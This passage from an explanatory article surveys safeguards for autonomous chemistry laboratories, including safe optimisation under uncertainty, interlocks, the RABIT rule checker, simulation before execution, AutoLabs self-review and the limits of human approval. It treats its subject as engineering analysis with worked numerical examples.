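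Here *μ*(*x*) is the predicted temperature, *σ*(*x*) is the prediction's uncertainty as a standard deviation, and *k* sets how cautious the search is. The software picks the condition with the best acquisition score among those that pass.

Suppose the limit is 120 °C and the surrogate predicts a peak of 90 °C for the chemist's next reaction, with an uncertainty of 15 degrees. With *k* at 2, the cautious end of the prediction is 90 + 30 = 120 °C, so the trial just passes. With *k* at 3, it is 135 °C, so the trial fails and the software searches for a milder one. Greater uncertainty therefore raises a trial's acquisition score but makes it less likely to pass the safety test.

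The search has to start from conditions that people already know are safe. Each result reduces the uncertainty about similar conditions, so the search can move on to slightly harsher ones. If milder trials cut the uncertainty from 15 degrees to 5, the chemist's software could accept a predicted peak of up to 110 °C. This makes the search slower, since some trials are run mainly so that others can be allowed. The search may also never find a good recipe if the only route to it passes through conditions that look unsafe.

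Passing the test doesn't guarantee safety. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, a trial that just passes at two standard deviations has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. In 100 such trials with independent errors, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 90%. If the test requires three standard deviations instead, that chance falls to 13%. Most trials in a search may be well inside the limit, but if yield rises with temperature, the best-scoring trials will tend to be close to it.

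The calculation also depends on the surrogate's usual assumption that similar conditions give similar results. This assumption is least reliable under the most dangerous conditions, such as those that cause a runaway reaction. There, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, so a small change in conditions can cause a very large rise in temperature.

### A thermometer that reads low

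Now suppose the thermometer reads 12 degrees too low. The surrogate was trained on its readings, so when it predicts 90 °C, the true expected temperature is 102 °C. The cautious end of the prediction should be 132 °C, which would rule out the trial, but the software calculates 120 °C and runs it. The chance of exceeding the limit is 12% instead of 2.3%.

More data make this worse, because the calculated uncertainty shrinks and the rule allows hotter reactions, while the 12-degree error stays the same. The table shows the hottest reaction the rule allows at each level of uncertainty.

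| Uncertainty | Highest prediction that passes | True expected temperature | Chance of exceeding 120 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 90 °C | 102 °C | 12% |
| 6 degrees | 108 °C | 120 °C | 50% |
| 3 degrees | 114 °C | 126 °C | 98% |

With an accurate thermometer, the last column would be 2.3% in every row. The safeguard fails because it relies on the same measurement as the search. The chemist could add a margin for calibration error, and 12 degrees would have stopped the first trial, but she would have to know roughly how wrong the thermometer might be.

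A second safeguard that doesn't use that thermometer gives better protection, just as a second instrument helps most when it doesn't share the first one's faults.

### Interlocks and fixed limits

A hardware interlock is a device that physically prevents an action, whatever command the software sends. At Liverpool, infrared beams cross the opening of the synthesis machine, and breaking a beam cuts the power to the door motors. The team also fitted an emergency stop button, a siren and flashing lights. For high-pressure work, *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and discs that burst at a set pressure. Both work even if the whole control system has failed.

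The argument for interlocks in autonomous laboratories relies mainly on engineering reasoning, because too few accidents have been recorded to compare laboratories with and without them. Interlocks are usually simple, but each one prevents only the event its designer thought of. Automation can also create hazards that an interlock doesn't remove. For example, people could open the Liverpool team's machine during a power cut until the team added motors to the doors.

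Fixed operating limits are a more flexible layer. *Safe-SDL* borrows from driverless cars the idea of an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a system may run by itself. For a chemistry laboratory, the limits might cover temperature, pressure (at most 80% of the vessel's rated maximum), the total energy stored in the chemicals, and which materials may touch. A program outside the agent checks each request against these limits.

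A limit on temperature alone may act too late, because a hot reaction can carry on heating after the heater turns off. The framework therefore also proposes control barrier functions, which restrict how fast the system may approach a limit. For temperature the rule is

heating rate ≤ *γ*(*T*ₘₐₓ − *T*)

With *T*ₘₐₓ at 120 °C and *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the mixture is allowed to warm by up to 3 degrees a minute at 90 °C, 1 degree a minute at 110 °C, and not at all at 120 °C. If the agent's command would exceed the limit, the controller substitutes the nearest permitted command. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the cooling is strong enough to keep warming within the limit and the temperature reading is correct. With the thermometer that reads 12 degrees low, the controller would allow warming until the mixture reached 132 °C.

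Wide limits allow more discoveries and more accidents. Nobody knows how much heat a new reaction will release, so the limits have to be conservative until someone has measured it. An agent that searches for new reactions would often run into this restriction.

### Rules about the room

Most built-in limits cover a single device. A hotplate can cap its own temperature, but a robot arm's own software may not prevent it from hitting another arm. RABIT, the tool that Wattoo and colleagues built for the Hein Lab, checks how the devices interact. It has 11 general rules, such as never moving an arm into a device whose door is closed, and 4 rules specific to that laboratory.

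1. RABIT intercepts each command before it reaches a device.
2. It checks the command against the current state of the room, for example whether the door is open. If the command breaks a rule, it stops the experiment and alerts someone.
3. It works out what state the room should be in after the command.
4. The device carries out the command, and RABIT asks the devices for their actual state. A mismatch also stops the experiment.

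To test RABIT, a colleague of the researchers acted as a careless programmer and introduced 16 dangerous bugs into experiment scripts. RABIT caught 8. After the researchers modified it, it caught 12, and adding a simulator of the robot arm's movements brought the total to 13. Since they made these changes after seeing which bugs RABIT had missed, 8 of 16 is the fairer estimate for new bugs. With only 16 bugs tested, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

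The bugs RABIT missed show what its rules left out. It accounted for the arm's dimensions but not for the vial in its grip, so the vial hit the platform. The gripper had no pressure sensor, so RABIT couldn't detect that an arm had failed to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued with the gripper empty. One arm silently skipped a move it couldn't make and would have gone straight to the next position, possibly through an obstacle.

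The checks took about 0.03 seconds per command without the simulator. Using the simulator raised this to about 2 seconds and more than doubled the running time. Most of that delay came from the simulator's graphical display, so the researchers expected to remove it. To set up the rules, one researcher spent about three hours entering the equipment details, and the developers then spent about four hours finding mistakes, including a position entered as negative that should have been positive.

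Stopping an experiment isn't always safe. A robot arm that halts while holding a volatile liquid leaves a hazard for anyone nearby. Wattoo and colleagues suggest that some situations need a planned safe state instead of an immediate stop.

RABIT raised no false alarms in these tests, which matters because people start ignoring alarms that are usually wrong. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of dangerous plans but flags 5% of safe ones. In 10,000 plans, it will raise 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones. Another laboratory at the same university had stopped using its safety sensors because of malfunctions and the risk of frequent false alarms.

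Cameras can cover parts of the room that such rules don't. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested Chemist Eye, which uses ordinary and heat-sensing cameras and a vision-language model to look for overheating, people who have collapsed and people without lab coats. It then tries to send the robots somewhere safer. In tests with data from the Liverpool laboratory, it spotted 88% of possible hazards and made the right decision 95% of the time. Because it misses about one hazard in eight, it is useful as an extra check but can't replace a smoke detector.

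### Simulation before execution

A simulation can test a whole plan before anything moves. *Safe-SDL* proposes treating each operation like a bank transaction. The software requests a change, reserves the equipment, simulates the change, checks the simulated path against the limits, makes the change and confirms the result. A failure at any step cancels the transaction. A person has to acknowledge the failure and find its cause before the system can try again.

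Checking what happens during an experiment matters as much as checking its end point. In the framework's main example, an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the plan, and the agent proposes adding the catalyst slowly over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a real intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give a date. It also leaves results from deployment to a future version.

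In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Google researchers Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) report a test with real equipment. Their system, VERID, keeps a running model of everything on a robot's workbench, and every block of commands has to pass a simulation before the robot runs it. In one case, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the agent switched to seven tips.

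Other mistakes passed the simulation. In another experiment, the agent had to halve the concentration of dyes in each of 11 steps. Because the tips were at the very bottom of the wells, dense dye stayed there and the liquids mixed poorly. Each step diluted most of the dyes by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent noticed the discrepancy in the measurements and suspected poor mixing, and a person found the cause by watching a video. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

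The simulator tracked volumes and positions but not how dye settles, so it could not detect the problem. The dye was harmless and the error only produced bad data, but it would matter more with a toxic substance. If each of the 11 steps diluted the substance 1.5 times instead of 2, the last well would be about 24 times as concentrated as planned. Delley and colleagues tested VERID only with dye and water, which was a sensible way to find such errors but leaves its protection against chemical hazards untested.

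A detailed simulation also takes time and needs data. A simple model of a familiar operation may finish in under a second, but *Safe-SDL* calls for detailed models of heat and reaction speed when there could be a runaway reaction. If the reaction is new, the data for those models may not exist yet.

### An agent that checks its own instructions

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs turns a scientist's request into instructions for a commercial laboratory robot. Before sending the instructions, it has a language model review them using a checklist that includes units, timing and transfers between plates. It can repeat the review until the model finds no more errors.

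R&D World reports that researchers tested 20 versions of AutoLabs on five experiments of increasing difficulty, running each version ten times. The final version produced instructions that loaded correctly every time for the first four experiments, with occasional problems on the fifth. The physical robot fully carried out two of the five. Instructions that load correctly can still be unsafe or describe the wrong experiment.

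Checking procedures against a checklist improved the order and form of the steps. An open-ended request to look for mistakes was better at finding wrong amounts of chemicals, but sometimes led to unnecessary steps, such as adding extra water. Giving the agent earlier procedures to consult helped one version of the system and harmed another.

Self-checking uses only computing time, but the model may miss its own mistakes. If it wrongly labels two chemicals as compatible, asking it again may produce the same answer. A fixed database of incompatible chemicals would be a more independent check.

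### Human approval

Most of these systems rely on people as the last safeguard. AutoLabs requires human review before the robot starts, and the Osprey framework, which Safe-SDL cites as a model, requires a person to approve each plan before the agent can use any hardware.

Reviewing every step would remove much of the speed that automation provides. If a chemist had spent one minute approving each of the 10,080 reactions in OpenAI and Molecule.one's project, the approvals would have taken 21 eight-hour days. At Molecule.one's rate of 12,000 reactions a week, approving each one would take five people working full-time. Some processes are also too fast for anyone to step in, such as a method of making materials that heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

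Approval can be much less burdensome if it comes at the right moment. The Liverpool team made its robots pause after each round of chemistry until a person had checked for spills and confirmed that the door could open. Restocking and safety checks together took about 30 minutes a day. The team later judged that the pause wasn't strictly necessary, though it protected other people in the room from accidental exposure. Most of the delay from such a pause may come from waiting for someone to arrive. If the robots finish at midnight and nobody comes in until eight, a five-minute check delays the experiment by about eight hours.

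Human reviewers also miss errors. An expert who worked with AutoLabs greatly improved its results, but still overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that spoiled a timed experiment. When users without that expertise answered the system's questions, its instructions were less accurate than when it worked without their input. The value of an approval therefore depends on the reviewer's knowledge and attention, and *Safe-SDL* warns that approval can become a formality as systems become faster and more complicated.

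Turner reports that after AutoDNA's developers published their results in *Nature*, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether the laboratory had enough oversight. People built the laboratory, prepared its reagents and interpreted some of its results, but AI agents planned and coordinated the experiments.

Safe-SDL's compromise is to start with close supervision and relax it as a system operates without incidents, typically over hundreds of operations. Any incident returns the system to closer supervision. But hundreds of operations are too few to rule out an incident rate that matters at scale. After 300 operations without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, a laboratory running 12,000 reactions a week would average 120 incidents a week, if each reaction counts as one operation. To bring the upper end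 below one incident a week, the laboratory would need about 36,000 operations without an incident, or three weeks of work. Even that record would apply only to reactions like the ones already run, and an agent looking for discoveries will keep proposing different ones.
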